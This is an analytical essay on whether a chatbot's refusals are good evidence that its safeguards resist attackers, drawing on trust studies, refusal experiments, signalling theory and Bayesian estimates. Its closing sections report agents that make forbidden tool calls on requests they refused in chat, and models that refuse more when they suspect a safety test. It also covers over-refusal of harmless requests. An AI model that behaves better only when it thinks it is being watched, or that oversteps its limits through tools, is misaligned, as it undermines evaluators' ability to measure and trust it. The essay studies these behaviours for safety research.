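Extrinsic trust comes from behaviour, as when patients trust a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. The evidence may be an expert's opinion, the system's record in actual use, or its results on test cases. The three refusals the teacher got are evidence of this kind, since they are the results of a very small test she ran herself.

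Jacovi and colleagues argue that extrinsic trust is trust in the evaluation. Ideally, only a system able to keep the commitment could pass. That requires test cases that resemble the situations where people will later rely on the system, conditions that don't change much afterwards, and a score that measures the commitment itself.

The teacher's test fails all of these requirements. She asked out of curiosity and gave up after two rewordings, while an attacker might disguise the request and keep trying for weeks. Attackers also change their methods, so even a thorough test goes out of date. And she counted refusals, when she should have measured whether anyone gets usable instructions.

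A professional's test should do better, but then the teacher has to decide whether to believe the professional. Jacovi and colleagues class that, like trust in a developer, as trust between people. Their definition of warranted trust does not cover either case, because people can let us down through bad luck as well as through lack of ability or intent. The three-step test can therefore show whether the teacher's trust changes with the strength of the chatbot's safeguards, but not whether she is right to believe the company's description of them.

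### From cues to perceived trustworthiness

Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, model how a system's actual trustworthiness relates to the trustworthiness a person perceives. They adapt the model from psychological work on how people judge one another. Nobody can observe extraversion directly, but if a colleague is talkative and wears colourful clothes, we may conclude that he is extraverted. The accuracy of such a judgement depends on whether the cues are relevant and available, and on whether the observer detects them and uses them well.

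The model helps show where judgments based on refusals go wrong. A refusal's relevance depends on the commitment being judged. Refusing a plain request is highly relevant to how the system treats plain requests, but much less so to how it treats skilled attackers. More relevant cues, such as the bypass cost, are available to ordinary users only if somebody publishes them. Detection can also fail, since a user who never asks for anything dangerous may never see a refusal, and she may not recognise one if the system gives her a harmless partial answer. Even a user who notices a relevant cue can misuse it, for example by deciding that a chatbot that refuses questions about bombs must also be accurate about medicine.

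Schlicker and colleagues add that different people can draw different conclusions about the same system. One may rely on her own experience and another on a certification label. Their judgements then become cues for others. If the teacher tells her colleagues that the chatbot is strict, they will form an opinion of its safeguards without testing them.

When opinions spread this way, weak evidence can look strong. Suppose 30 teachers each tell the head teacher that the chatbot refuses dangerous questions. She may think she has 30 independent reports on its safeguards, but if they all tried the same obvious question, they only repeated one easy test. She would learn more from one person who spent a month trying to get past the safeguards.

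### Asking people and watching them

Researchers can ask people whether they trust a system or watch whether they rely on it. In Mehrotra and colleagues' review, about 40% of the papers used people's own reports, about 26% used behaviour and about 20% used both. The rest contained no user study.

The most common behavioural measure is agreement. A participant and an AI system judge the same cases, and researchers count how often the participant accepts the system's correct answers and rejects its wrong ones. Other researchers count how often participants switch from their own answer to the system's, or calculate in advance how many tasks participants should delegate to the system and compare that with how many they actually delegate.

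Such measures let researchers check each decision, but people can rely on a system for reasons other than trust. Schlicker and colleagues mention time pressure and social conformity. People who trust a system may also still do the job themselves if a mistake would have very serious consequences. Confidence in one's own skill also affects reliance. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which operators did not use automation if they trusted it less than they trusted themselves.

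Behavioural measures of trust work especially poorly for safeguards against attackers. The teacher can accept or reject a chatbot's answer about fractions, but she has no say in how it responds when a stranger asks for help with an attack. Researchers can observe even less about people who never use chatbots. They could perhaps look at whether schools keep up their own precautions or whether people support stricter rules for developers, but many other things affect those decisions. To measure public trust in safeguards, researchers will probably have to rely mainly on what people tell them.

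Questionnaires also have serious problems. Mehrotra and colleagues point out that a rating on a trust scale is hard to compare with a system's performance. If users rate their trust in a chatbot at 5 out of 7 and it stops 90 out of 100 attackers, it is unclear whether they trust it too much or too little. Researchers can avoid this difficulty by looking only at whether trust rises and falls with trustworthiness. But trust can move in the right direction and still be far too low, as when people distrust a nearly perfect system and distrust a perfect one slightly less.

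The question put to the users of Oak and Reed avoids this problem, because their estimates and the test results both count the attackers stopped. But an estimate is only part of trust. Two people who both expect a chatbot to stop 90 attackers out of 100 may disagree about whether ten successful attackers are an acceptable risk.

Scharowski and colleagues examined the questionnaire that researchers use most often to measure trust in AI. Jian, Bisantz and Drury published it in 2000. It has seven items about trust and five about distrust, and its designers treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale. Scharowski and colleagues showed 1,485 people in the United States two short videos each, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. The system worked well in one video and made serious mistakes in the other.

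A single trust score fitted the answers poorly. Separate scores for trust and distrust fitted better, although one of the usual measures of fit still fell short of its target. The correlation between the two scores was −0.70, whereas Jian and colleagues had found an almost perfect −0.95 or −0.96. This suggests someone can have both high trust and high distrust, perhaps because she trusts a chatbot to write poems but checks every scientific reference it gives her. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation, that people respond differently to negatively worded items.

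Visser and colleagues also favour separate measures. They argue that lowering people's trust would make them rely less on a system even when it is right, whereas the ability to spot reasons not to rely on it prevents overtrust. The distinction is appealing for chatbots, since a single score could not distinguish a user who has good reason to doubt the safeguards from one who has never thought about them. The evidence for it is limited, though, and Visser and colleagues acknowledge that few researchers have tried to test it.

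A further criticism is that participants often have little at stake. Jacovi and colleagues hold that asking people whether they trust a system with a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness, because nothing bad can happen to them. Mehrotra and colleagues found some risk in 78.3% of the user studies they reviewed, but it was usually the risk of losing points or missing a bonus payment. Only one study set a physically risky task, taking apart vehicle batteries. In Scharowski and colleagues' experiment, people who watched a video of the accurate chatbot rated the risk at about 8 out of 100, so by Jacovi and colleagues' standard the video may have called for little trust. An experiment on safeguards would have to make participants feel that a chatbot might help somebody hurt them, which is much harder to arrange than the risk of missing a bonus payment.

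About a third of the studies in the review measured trust only once. A single measurement is enough to compare Oak's users with Reed's, but it cannot show whether the same person would revise her opinion after Oak's safeguards weakened. Mehrotra and colleagues also report Miller's view that researchers cannot tell whether they have calibrated people's trust in a system if they never vary its trustworthiness.

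Scharowski and colleagues varied a chatbot's trustworthiness by making it accurate or inaccurate. The accurate version got an average trust score of 4.57 out of 7, and the inaccurate one got 2.00. People's trust can evidently follow trustworthiness very closely when the failures are as obvious as they were here, where the inaccurate chatbot claimed that 50 is bigger than 5000 and that the sky is brown. An ordinary user gets no such warning from a chatbot with weak safeguards, because it can refuse her request for a bomb recipe and still fail in a stranger's conversation that she will never see.

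## What people conclude when they see a refusal

The teacher took three refusals as a sign that her chatbot would not help an attacker. People who worry about misplaced trust in chatbots often assume that many users reason as she did, but experiments have so far given little support for this. They show mainly that refusals annoy people, and researchers rarely asked participants about trust in a system's safeguards.

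Being annoyed by a refusal doesn't mean that a user trusts the system less, because liking, satisfaction and trust are different. She likes one answer better than another if she would choose it, is satisfied if she is pleased with how the system handled her request, and trusts the system if she counts on it to keep some commitment. A traveller may resent giving up her penknife at the airport and still feel safer on the plane because everyone else had to give up theirs. Similarly, the chatbot's refusals might irritate the teacher and also make her more confident that it would refuse a stranger.

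### Refusals for lack of knowledge

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested whether people think a system's answers are more accurate if it sometimes declines to give one. They recruited 599 adults in the United States, nearly three quarters of whom used AI tools at least a few times a week. Each participant went through 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. The responses appeared on screen as if a chatbot were typing them, but the researchers had prepared them all in advance and made half of the answers false.

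The study divided participants into five groups. One group saw nine true answers, nine false ones and no refusals. Two groups saw eight true answers, eight false ones and two refusals. The other two saw seven true answers, seven false ones and four refusals. Each refusal read "I'm unable to answer that question" or nearly the same. In one group of each pair, the refusals also included a reason, either that the system had found too little information or that the information conflicted.

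None of the questions was dangerous, and the reasons for refusing concerned only missing or conflicting information. The experiment therefore provides evidence on whether refusals make people trust a system's accuracy, not on whether they make people trust it to refuse attackers' requests.

Participants rated the accuracy of each answer from 1 to 5, and their ratings were about the same whether the system had refused two questions, four or none. Chance alone would produce differences this large about 79% of the time. Participants also didn't think that a system that sometimes refused was more confident in the answers it did give. They rated the true answers about 0.8 points more accurate than the false ones, so inattention alone doesn't explain these results.

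The participants might have had a good reason to give the system no credit for caution. A system that declines to answer when it is unsure should make fewer mistakes when it does answer, but exactly half of the answers were false in every group. The participants could see those answers and judge for themselves. The teacher never sees attackers' conversations, so a refusal might influence her more than it influenced these participants.

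Participants also rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5. They were most satisfied with true answers, less satisfied with false ones and least satisfied with refusals. Unexplained refusals scored about 1.2. Giving a reason raised this to 1.91 in the group that saw two refusals, but only to 1.41 in the group that saw four. The smaller rise could easily be due to chance.

Participants rated each response separately and did not know for certain which answers were wrong. Because they never chose between a wrong answer and a refusal, their ratings do not show that people prefer wrong answers to refusals, though Nahar and colleagues come close to saying so. Someone who suspects that an answer is wrong can still look it up, but she has nothing to check after a refusal. The low ratings for refusals still matter because developers use human ratings to train their models. Nahar and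 colleagues warn that this could teach a model to guess in cases where it should decline.

At the end, participants rated the whole system on 13 items, some about trust, such as whether it was trustworthy and reliable, and others about whether it was friendly, useful or likable. The five groups gave similar ratings on average, although people with a strong dislike of uncertainty favoured the system that never refused by 0.41 points out of 5. The researchers averaged all 13 items into one score because people who rated the system highly on one item tended to rate it highly on the others. This is a reasonable way to measure a general impression, but it could hide a gain in trustworthiness if friendliness fell by a similar amount. Nahar and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people found systems that withheld uncertain predictions just as competent and trustworthy as systems that always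 made one.

One of the closing questions, about whether participants saw an AI system's refusal to answer as a sign of integrity, came closer to the teacher's reasoning. The average response was 3.03, almost exactly in the middle of the scale. Two related items, about feeling reassured when a system admits its limits and about refusing being more ethical than risking a falsehood, averaged 3.72 and 4.12. The paper labels all three items as reverse-coded but doesn't make clear whether the averages are from before or after the reversal, so these two could indicate agreement or disagreement, while the integrity average is close to neutral either way.

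### Refusals for safety reasons

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, studied refusals of requests that might be harmful. Their 480 participants, also in the United States, each rated eight responses. The requests touched on dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. They were worded neutrally, and participants had to imagine a motive for each one. For example, some participants asked how companies prevent network intrusions while imagining they were protecting an employer, and others while imagining they wanted to break in.

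The researchers compared five kinds of response. In a full answer, the chatbot gave everything requested. In a partial answer, it gave general information without usable detail and did not say that anything was missing. In a redirection, it declined the request but offered help with something related. The other two were refusals, one with a reason and one without. For some participants, the chatbot fully answered the innocent requests but not the malicious ones, and for others it did the reverse.

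Participants rated the responses on scales from 1 to 7. The averages below follow from the regression coefficients that Zheng and colleagues report.

| Response | Satisfaction | Ethical appropriateness | Willingness to use again | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 5.96 | 5.49 | 2.30 |
| Partial answer | 4.11 | 5.34 | 4.28 | 3.41 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.84 | 4.51 | 3.30 | 4.61 |
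| Redirection | 2.78 | 4.25 | 3.24 | 4.57 |
| Flat refusal | 2.07 | 3.60 | 2.51 | 5.15 |

Flat refusals, the easiest to recognise, did worst on every measure. Partial answers did best among the ways of holding back, and they are the hardest to recognise as refusals. A developer that wanted satisfied customers would therefore have a reason to make refusals less visible, whatever the effect on the safeguards behind them. However, Zheng and colleagues found that the nine language models they examined gave partial answers less often than they refused in other ways.

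The ratings of ethical appropriateness are the closest measure of how participants judged the system's principles. Adding up the coefficients in the paper's more detailed analysis gives an average of about 3.1 for a flat refusal of an innocent request and about 4.1 for a flat refusal of a malicious one, so participants gave the chatbot some credit for refusing malicious requests rather than innocent ones. But they rated a full answer to a malicious request much higher, at about 5.8.

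This does not show that people want chatbots to help criminals. One request was "How do vaccines work?", and the malicious version asked participants to imagine they were writing a speech against vaccination. Another was about the benefits of a balanced diet. The researchers had checked that none of the responses contained anything harmful, and refusing to explain a balanced diet looks silly whatever the user intends. A request for a bomb recipe might produce very different ratings. Participants who took their malicious role seriously also had a reason to resent a refusal, and the researchers could not verify who had stayed in the role.

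Zheng and colleagues did not ask about trust. Willingness to use the chatbot again is an imperfect measure of it, since a person might stop using a strict chatbot precisely because she is confident that it will keep refusing her.

Other studies of safety refusals have similar findings and the same limitation. *"As an AI Language Model, I Cannot"* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared several styles of denial, covering both things a model cannot do and things its policies forbid. According to Nahar and colleagues' summary, people found brief denials without a justification more frustrating than informative denials, and less useful, appropriate and relevant. This agrees with the low ratings of flat refusals in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, but it concerns the quality of a reply, not confidence in the system.

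*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Stefan Pasch, 2025) analyzed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a request, see answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. Refusals on ethical grounds won much less often than ordinary answers, and less often than refusals on technical grounds. The penalty for ethical refusals was smaller when the request was highly sensitive, such as one involving illegal content.

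These votes are useful because people wrote the requests themselves and did not have to imagine a motive. The smaller penalty for sensitive requests suggests that voters sometimes recognise a refusal as the right response. Still, a vote shows which of two replies a person preferred, and most people who ask a question want an answer. A voter could pick the model that answered her and still conclude that the one that refused was safer.

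An ethical reason for a refusal may be worse received than a technical one because, as Li and colleagues point out, the reason also assigns responsibility for the refusal. A claim of inability puts the responsibility on the system, an appeal to company rules on the developer, and an appeal to ethics on the person who asked. Li and colleagues suggest that this could affect whether users change their behaviour, distrust the model or reword the request. This is only a hypothesis, because they studied the wording of refusals, not people's reactions. If it is right, many developers have chosen an unpopular style, since most of the models in the sample gave ethical reasons for refusing.

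### Motives that people read into refusals

Rating scales show how much people dislike refusals but reveal little about what people think a refusal means. The study of mental health conversations by Tang and colleagues is more helpful because it followed a survey with interviews of six users and ten professionals. Only 13 of the 32 users surveyed had met a refusal while seeking support. The six user interviews show how much reactions vary, but they are too few to show how common any reaction is.

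One man mentioned to a chatbot that alcohol made him more tired as he got older, and it replied that it could not give medical advice. He said he no longer felt it was on his side, and he began to wonder how the information he had shared might be used. Another user thought flat refusals were messages from the company, in a voice clearly different from the chatbot's own. A third knew that a chatbot was only a machine with safety rules, but still felt "kind of betrayed" when it would not help during an online quarrel. People can feel this way even if, as some philosophers argue, a machine cannot betray anyone.

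A woman who used a chatbot for companionship said the first flat refusal she received made her feel ashamed. But she came to prefer flat refusals to gentle redirections, because she could at least tell when a safeguard was at work. The redirections were mixed in with ordinary conversation, and she felt they spoiled the voice she relied on for support. Her experience is a reason to be cautious about the popularity of partial answers in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. Participants rated each response immediately after a single exchange, so they had no time to become suspicious of answers that quietly left something out.

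People can also come to see a refusal more favourably over time. One user was angry when a chatbot stopped discussing a subject and told him to seek help, but later decided it had done the right thing. On the survey's seven-point scale from harmful to helpful, participants gave refusals an average of 3.49 for their short-term effect and 4.07 for their long-term effect. Tang and colleagues did not follow participants over those weeks or months, so the second figure reflects what participants predicted would happen. It still suggests that experiments that question people seconds after a refusal could miss some respect that develops later.

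The interviews were about emotional support, so they unsurprisingly contain little about protection from attackers. The man who had mentioned alcohol came closest to discussing this. He accepted that developers have to build in safeguards against people who manipulate chatbots, but objected that most users aren't doing this and only want help. He understood what the safeguards were for, but that doesn't mean he believed they work.

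### Trust in people who follow rules

Research on moral judgement gives the best reason to think that refusals could earn trust after all. *Inference of Trustworthiness From Intuitive Moral Judgments* (Everett, Pizarro and Crockett, 2016) examined how people see someone who holds that certain acts, such as killing one person to save several, are wrong whatever the benefits. Across five studies, participants considered such people more moral and trustworthy than those who would make the sacrifice. They also preferred them as partners and trusted them more in economic games, which is stronger evidence than a rating because players stand to lose something if they misplace their trust. *People Expect Artificial Moral Advisors to Be More Utilitarian and Distrust Utilitarian Moral Advisors* (Myers and Everett, 2025) extended this work to AI. In four studies with 2,604 participants, people trusted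 AI advisers less than human ones, and they especially distrusted advisers of either kind who put the best overall outcome ahead of moral rules. They also expected AI to give that kind of advice. A chatbot that refuses on principle might therefore impress people, partly because they did not expect it to put rules first.

The participants in these studies, however, judged how someone else had resolved a dilemma; none of them had a request refused. This could explain why the two bodies of research seem to disagree, because a refusal may irritate the person refused but reassure an observer. The findings about people may also not apply to chatbots. Someone who refuses to sacrifice a stranger probably reveals something about how he would behave on other occasions, while a chatbot that refuses a plain request may grant it if it is reworded.

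### What surveys of public trust ask

Large surveys suggest that the public is far from confident about AI. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, found that 46% were willing to trust AI systems, and that people had more faith in the systems' abilities than in their safety. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) reported that 59% of American adults had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

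If refusals do win people over, they had not won over a majority by the time of these surveys, in 2024 and early 2025. The surveys measured attitudes to AI or AI companies in general. Gillespie and colleagues also covered safeguards, but only in the broad sense of laws and oversight, and 70% of their respondents thought that AI needed regulation. We therefore cannot tell from these results whether people who have seen a chatbot refuse a dangerous request are more confident that it would stop an attacker. A respondent might distrust AI companies with her personal data and still assume that no chatbot would explain how to make a bomb.

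### People who only hear about refusals

No participant in these studies was asked how likely a chatbot is to help a stranger do harm, the question the teacher answered for herself. None of the experiments on refusals compared systems with strong and weak safeguards, so they cannot show whether people's trust is warranted.

Nahar and colleagues' and Zheng and colleagues' experiments also leave out most of the people who could be harmed, since the participants who saw refusals read them on their own screens. A pupil's grandmother who has never opened a chatbot can learn about refusals only secondhand, for instance from the teacher, a newspaper or a company announcement. No chatbot has refused a request of hers, so she may judge a refusal as kindly as the onlookers in the studies of moral dilemmas judged people who kept to a rule.

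Public accounts of how chatbots handle dangerous requests are selective. Newspapers are more likely to report that a chatbot helped a bomber than that it refused to provide a bomb recipe, while companies have an incentive to publicize the refusals. Two people who have never used a chatbot could therefore form very different opinions of the same safeguards, one from reading newspapers and the other from reading company announcements.

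An experiment on people who do not use chatbots would be fairly cheap. Researchers could randomly assign them to read that a chatbot had either refused to explain how to make a bomb or answered a harmless question about cooking, then ask them to estimate how many of 100 determined attackers the chatbot would stop. If the first group gave higher estimates, reading about a refusal would be enough to raise trust. A third group could read about the same refusal and also learn that a professional tester had got round the safeguards in 20 minutes. If this group's estimates were as high as the first group's, that would be worrying, because the refusal would have influenced its members more than the evidence that the safeguards were weak.

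## What a refusal is evidence for

The more often a chatbot with weak safeguards would also refuse, the less a refusal should raise anyone's confidence. Economists and sociologists have studied the same problem in job applicants and taxi passengers, whose important qualities are also hidden and who may have reasons to fake them.

### Signals that are cheap to copy

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) asks how an employer can tell good applicants from poor ones before hiring them. The employer cannot see how productive an applicant will be, but she can see some of the applicant's characteristics. Spence uses the term "signals" for those that applicants can change, such as their education.

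In his example, less productive workers are worth 1 to the employer and more productive workers are worth 2. Education makes nobody more productive, but less productive workers have to spend twice as much money and effort to get it. Getting *y* units of education costs a less productive worker *y* and a more productive worker *y*/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who got the education would be left with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so she does better to skip it and take 1. A more productive worker would be left with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so she gets the education. Only the more productive workers get educated, so the employer's belief that educated applicants are more productive is true.

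The same thing happens if the employer sets the bar anywhere between 1 and 2. But if education cost both groups *y*/2, everyone would get it, and the employer would learn nothing from a degree. In Spence's model, a signal stays informative only if it costs more for less capable people.

In "Trust in Signs" (2001), Michael Bacharach and Diego Gambetta applied this idea to trust. As Möllering (2006) summarises their argument, people must read signs of trustworthiness before they decide whether to trust. A sign is reliable if a trustworthy person can show it and an untrustworthy one cannot. Otherwise untrustworthy people can copy it, which Bacharach and Gambetta call mimicry. Gambetta and Heather Hamill later studied taxi drivers in Belfast and New York, who risk picking up a robber posing as a customer. They found that drivers gave more weight to signs that were hard to fake, such as old age,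 than to signs that were easy to fake, such as a warm smile.

A chatbot's refusal of a plain request for a bomb recipe is weak evidence that it is well protected, because a weakly protected chatbot can easily be made to refuse too. Its developer can train it on a few thousand obvious requests, or add a filter that blocks messages containing the words "make a bomb". Neither measure would do much against someone who disguises the request.

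Even small, freely downloadable models refuse most harmful requests in conversation. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them, and seven refused at least 89% of the time. Refusal rates were lower in *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026), where five models refused 44% to 76% of a different set of requests, some of which included role-play or a justification.

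A developer that fixes whatever customers and journalists try will fix the plain requests first, so it can end up with convincing refusals and weak safeguards without meaning to deceive anyone. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013), a game-theory paper about people who pretend to be something they are not, concludes that the amount of mimicry depends on how much the people who might be fooled care about catching it. If something similar holds for chatbots, customers who check only whether a chatbot refuses to explain how to build a bomb give developers little reason to guard against other requests.

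### How much one refusal should change an estimate

Möllering objects that the theory fits real life only loosely, since taxi drivers could not perfectly distinguish customers from robbers even by combining several signs. Refusals are also imperfect signs. We can calculate how much evidence they provide with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A probability of 50% means odds of 1, and a probability of 75% means odds of 3. Suppose every chatbot is either robust, meaning that it would stop most determined attackers, or fragile, meaning that it would not. Then:

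odds of "robust" after the evidence = odds before × *p*(evidence if robust) / *p*(evidence if fragile)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. It equals 1 if robust and fragile chatbots would produce the evidence equally often, in which case the evidence shouldn't change anyone's mind.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a robust chatbot refuses 99% of direct harmful requests and a fragile one refuses 95%. One refusal then multiplies the odds that a chatbot is robust by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. Suppose also that 80% of robust chatbots and 5% of fragile ones would withstand a week of attacks by a skilled tester. The table shows what someone should conclude if she initially gives the chatbot a 50% or 10% chance of being robust, assuming that separate refusals are independent.

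| Evidence | Chance if robust | Chance if fragile | Odds multiplied by | 50% becomes | 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One refusal | 99% | 95% | 1.04 | 51% | 10% |
| Three refusals | 97% | 86% | 1.13 | 53% | 11% |
| Twenty refusals | 82% | 36% | 2.28 | 70% | 20% |
| Withstanding the skilled test | 80% | 5% | 16 | 94% | 64% |
| One harmful answer to a direct request | 1% | 5% | 0.2 | 17% | 2% |

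The three refusals the teacher saw should barely change her estimate. She would need about 67 independent refusals to learn as much as she would from the skilled test. The skilled test is more informative because fragile chatbots usually fail it but nearly always pass hers.

The conclusion also depends on the starting estimate. Someone who starts out thinking that only one chatbot in ten is robust should still think, after 20 refusals, that this one is probably fragile. Even the skilled test should leave her with considerable doubt about its robustness.

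Real safeguards vary in strength, and nobody knows the true percentages, but the basic result does not depend on these particular numbers. If fragile chatbots refuse direct requests 95% of the time, a single refusal can multiply the odds that a chatbot is robust by at most 1/0.95, or about 1.05, even if robust chatbots always refuse.

### What a refusal does show

A refusal is much better evidence if the alternative is a chatbot with no safeguards. Suppose an unprotected chatbot would refuse a bomb request only 5% of the time. One refusal multiplies the odds that the chatbot has some protection by almost 20, so a teacher who thought protection was 50% likely should now think it is 95% likely. The teacher can reasonably conclude that somebody wrote a policy and paid to have the model trained on it.

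A refusal may also be evidence of safeguards that customers never see. Refusals irritate customers, as the experiments on satisfaction showed, so a developer that cares only about sales has a reason to avoid them. A developer that accepts the irritation may care about preventing harm, and may therefore have invested in other safeguards. In Spence's terms, refusing would cost a developer indifferent to harm more, because it gets nothing in return for annoying its customers.

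Refusing to provide bomb recipes is weak evidence that a developer cares about more than sales. Few paying customers want one, and even a developer that cared only about sales would be embarrassed by a news story about its chatbot supplying one. Refusing borderline requests is stronger evidence because it loses more business, but it also turns away many innocent people. A developer with good motives may still have weak safeguards.

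Failures to refuse are more informative than refusals. With the numbers in the table, one harmful answer to a direct request outweighs 39 independent refusals. It also matters for judging the harder attacks, since nobody needs to disguise a request that the chatbot grants when asked plainly. Both points apply only if the answer contains dangerous detail.

### Asking the same thing again

The figure of 70% after 20 refusals holds only if the refusals are independent. Once we know whether a chatbot is robust or fragile, learning that it refused one request must not help us predict whether it will refuse the next. Refusals of reworded versions of the same request are not independent.

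Suppose 95% of fragile chatbots had training that covered bombs and refuse every plain bomb question, however the user words it, while the other 5% answer them all. The first refusal shows that a chatbot is not one of the 5%, and the next 19 add nothing. In a milder version, a robust chatbot that has refused once refuses a rewording 99.8% of the time, and a fragile one does so 99.5% of the time. Each further refusal then multiplies the odds that the chatbot is robust by only 1.003. After 20 refusals, the probability that it is robust has risen from 50% to 52%. After the three refusals the teacher saw, it is about 51%.

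Asking again in the same conversation is probably worse still, because the model produces its next reply from text that includes its earlier refusal.

Attackers can also repeat a request. If a chatbot had an independent 1% chance of complying each time, someone who asked 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting an answer, so the chatbot would not be robust. The 1% in the example must therefore mean that a few particular requests succeed, while the chatbot consistently refuses the others.

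The teacher would learn more by asking about poisons, burglary and stolen passwords, in several languages and styles. But these would all be direct requests. Spence notes that a characteristic can be a signal for some types of jobs and not for others, because it may be easier to acquire for people with one ability but not for people with another. The teacher would therefore learn little from even a thousand varied refusals about how the system responds to disguised requests.

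### Misuse that ordinary users never see

Spence's employer has an advantage over the teacher because she finds out how productive workers are some time after hiring them. If educated workers disappoint her, she stops paying extra for education. The teacher never finds out what happened in the conversations of people who tried harder than she did.

Spence mentions a case like hers. Some applicants may stay out of a particular job market altogether, so employers there never see how they would have performed. "No data are forthcoming," he writes, and a mistaken belief about these applicants can persist indefinitely.

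What the public does see of chatbot behavior is also a biased sample. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot for dangerous help. 950 ask plainly, get a refusal and give up. The other 50 disguise their requests, and 30 of them succeed. Some of the 950 may mention the refusal to a friend or post it online, while the 30 have good reason to keep quiet. If the developer weakened the safeguards so that 45 of the 50 succeeded, the public would still hear about refusals from the same 950 people.

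The absence of bad news is similarly weak evidence that a chatbot is robust. A victim may never learn that her attacker used one. Suppose the public has a 5% chance of hearing about serious misuse within a year if the chatbot is fragile, and a 1% chance if it is robust. A year without such news then multiplies the odds of "robust" by 0.99/0.95, the same factor as a single refusal.

Selective reporting can also make a chatbot look worse than it is, because hobbyists and researchers like to publish their successes. If a robust chatbot refuses 99% of direct requests, somebody who tries 1,000 different ones will almost certainly find a few that work and can post only those. The posted answers shouldn't change anyone's estimate of the chatbot's robustness much, since a fragile chatbot would also have given some. To weigh a published failure, readers need to know how many attempts came before it.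 The failure can still be harmful, because an attacker can copy the request that worked.

### From refusing to acting

Developers increasingly sell their models as agents, systems that act through tools such as email, databases and payment software. A school might let one enter grades. A teacher who has seen her chatbot decline to write something may assume that the same model would also decline to do something harmful.

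Gupta and colleagues tested that assumption. They wrote matched versions of harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. One version was an ordinary chat message, and another gave the model tools, such as one for changing a student's grade. A program checked the model's tool calls against 20 forbidden actions, such as writing "skip_approval" where an approval number belonged.

The researchers then counted how often each model, once it had tools, made a forbidden call on requests it had refused in chat. The share ranged from 10% to 52%. Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-70B refused almost equally often in chat, about three times in four. Yet with tools, Qwen made a forbidden call on 52% of the requests it had refused, and Llama on 23%. Nobody could have predicted that difference from their chat refusal rates. The lowest share, Command R's 10%, is less reassuring than it looks, because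 the model rarely used its tools at all, and whenever it did use them on a harmful request, the call was unsafe.

Rodríguez and colleagues found a similar gap on a different set of tasks. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94% of harmful requests in conversation but only 10% when it was given the relevant tools and told to act. Gemma-4-12B's refusal rate fell much less, from 94% to 78%. Ministral-3-8B refused least often in conversation, but with tools it refused more often than two models that had refused far more in conversation. For a buyer, ranking the models by their refusals in chat would have been a poor guide to their behaviour as agents.

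Showing a model the tools lowered its refusal rate, even when the researchers told it to reply in words. Rodríguez and colleagues found that the models' internal activity still clearly distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. With tools present, however, a refusal required a much stronger internal sign of harm. The weakness seems to be in turning that information into a refusal.

Both studies used open models much less capable than the leading commercial ones, although Rodríguez and colleagues cite earlier work that found the same gap in frontier models. Gupta and colleagues' tool prompts also mentioned the tools explicitly, so the prompts differed in wording as well as setting. Companies that deploy agents can reduce the problem by adding safety reminders to the standing instructions. When Gupta and colleagues did this, Gemma-3-27B's share of forbidden calls fell from 25% to 3%,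 but Qwen's fell only from 63% to 39%.

Refusals are also no evidence of whether an agent will overstep its limits during an innocent task. If the teacher asks an agent to tidy up her class records and it deletes another teacher's files, there was no harmful request for it to refuse.

### Models that recognise tests

The skilled test in the table was much stronger evidence than 20 refusals, but only if a chatbot behaves the same way with testers as with real attackers. It may behave better when it recognises a test, as drivers slow down when they see a speed camera. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested "evaluation awareness".

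Frontier models can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use much better than chance, according to research reviewed in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models and found that a simple statistical program could separate test prompts from real ones using only a model's internal activity. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the program scored above 0.7 for each model. This shows that the information is present in the models, but not that their behaviour depends on it.

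Some models mention in their written reasoning that they may be in a test, and they tend to refuse more when they do. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) ran 55 adversarial requests through Qwen3-32B about 500 times each. The model refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning did not mention a test, 42.6% when it mentioned only a test of ability, such as following instructions, and 79.8% when it mentioned a test of the model's safety.

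Zhuang and Aranguri chose those 55 requests because they prompted the most talk of testing, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere. Some requests may also make the model both more suspicious and more likely to refuse. When every request is given equal weight, the gap narrows but is still large, at 38.8% against 73.6%. The researchers also inserted remarks about testing into the model's reasoning to see whether its behaviour changed, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction of the effect, so the question remains open.

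Evidence from a commercial model also supports this. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment from the system card, or report, that Anthropic published with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. When researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. Bharadwaj summarises work by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute that found that newer open models more often talk about being tested, and that this inflates their measured safety. But in other experiments on open models, adding or removing such remarks changed the answers only slightly. The size of the effect probably varies widely between models and tests.

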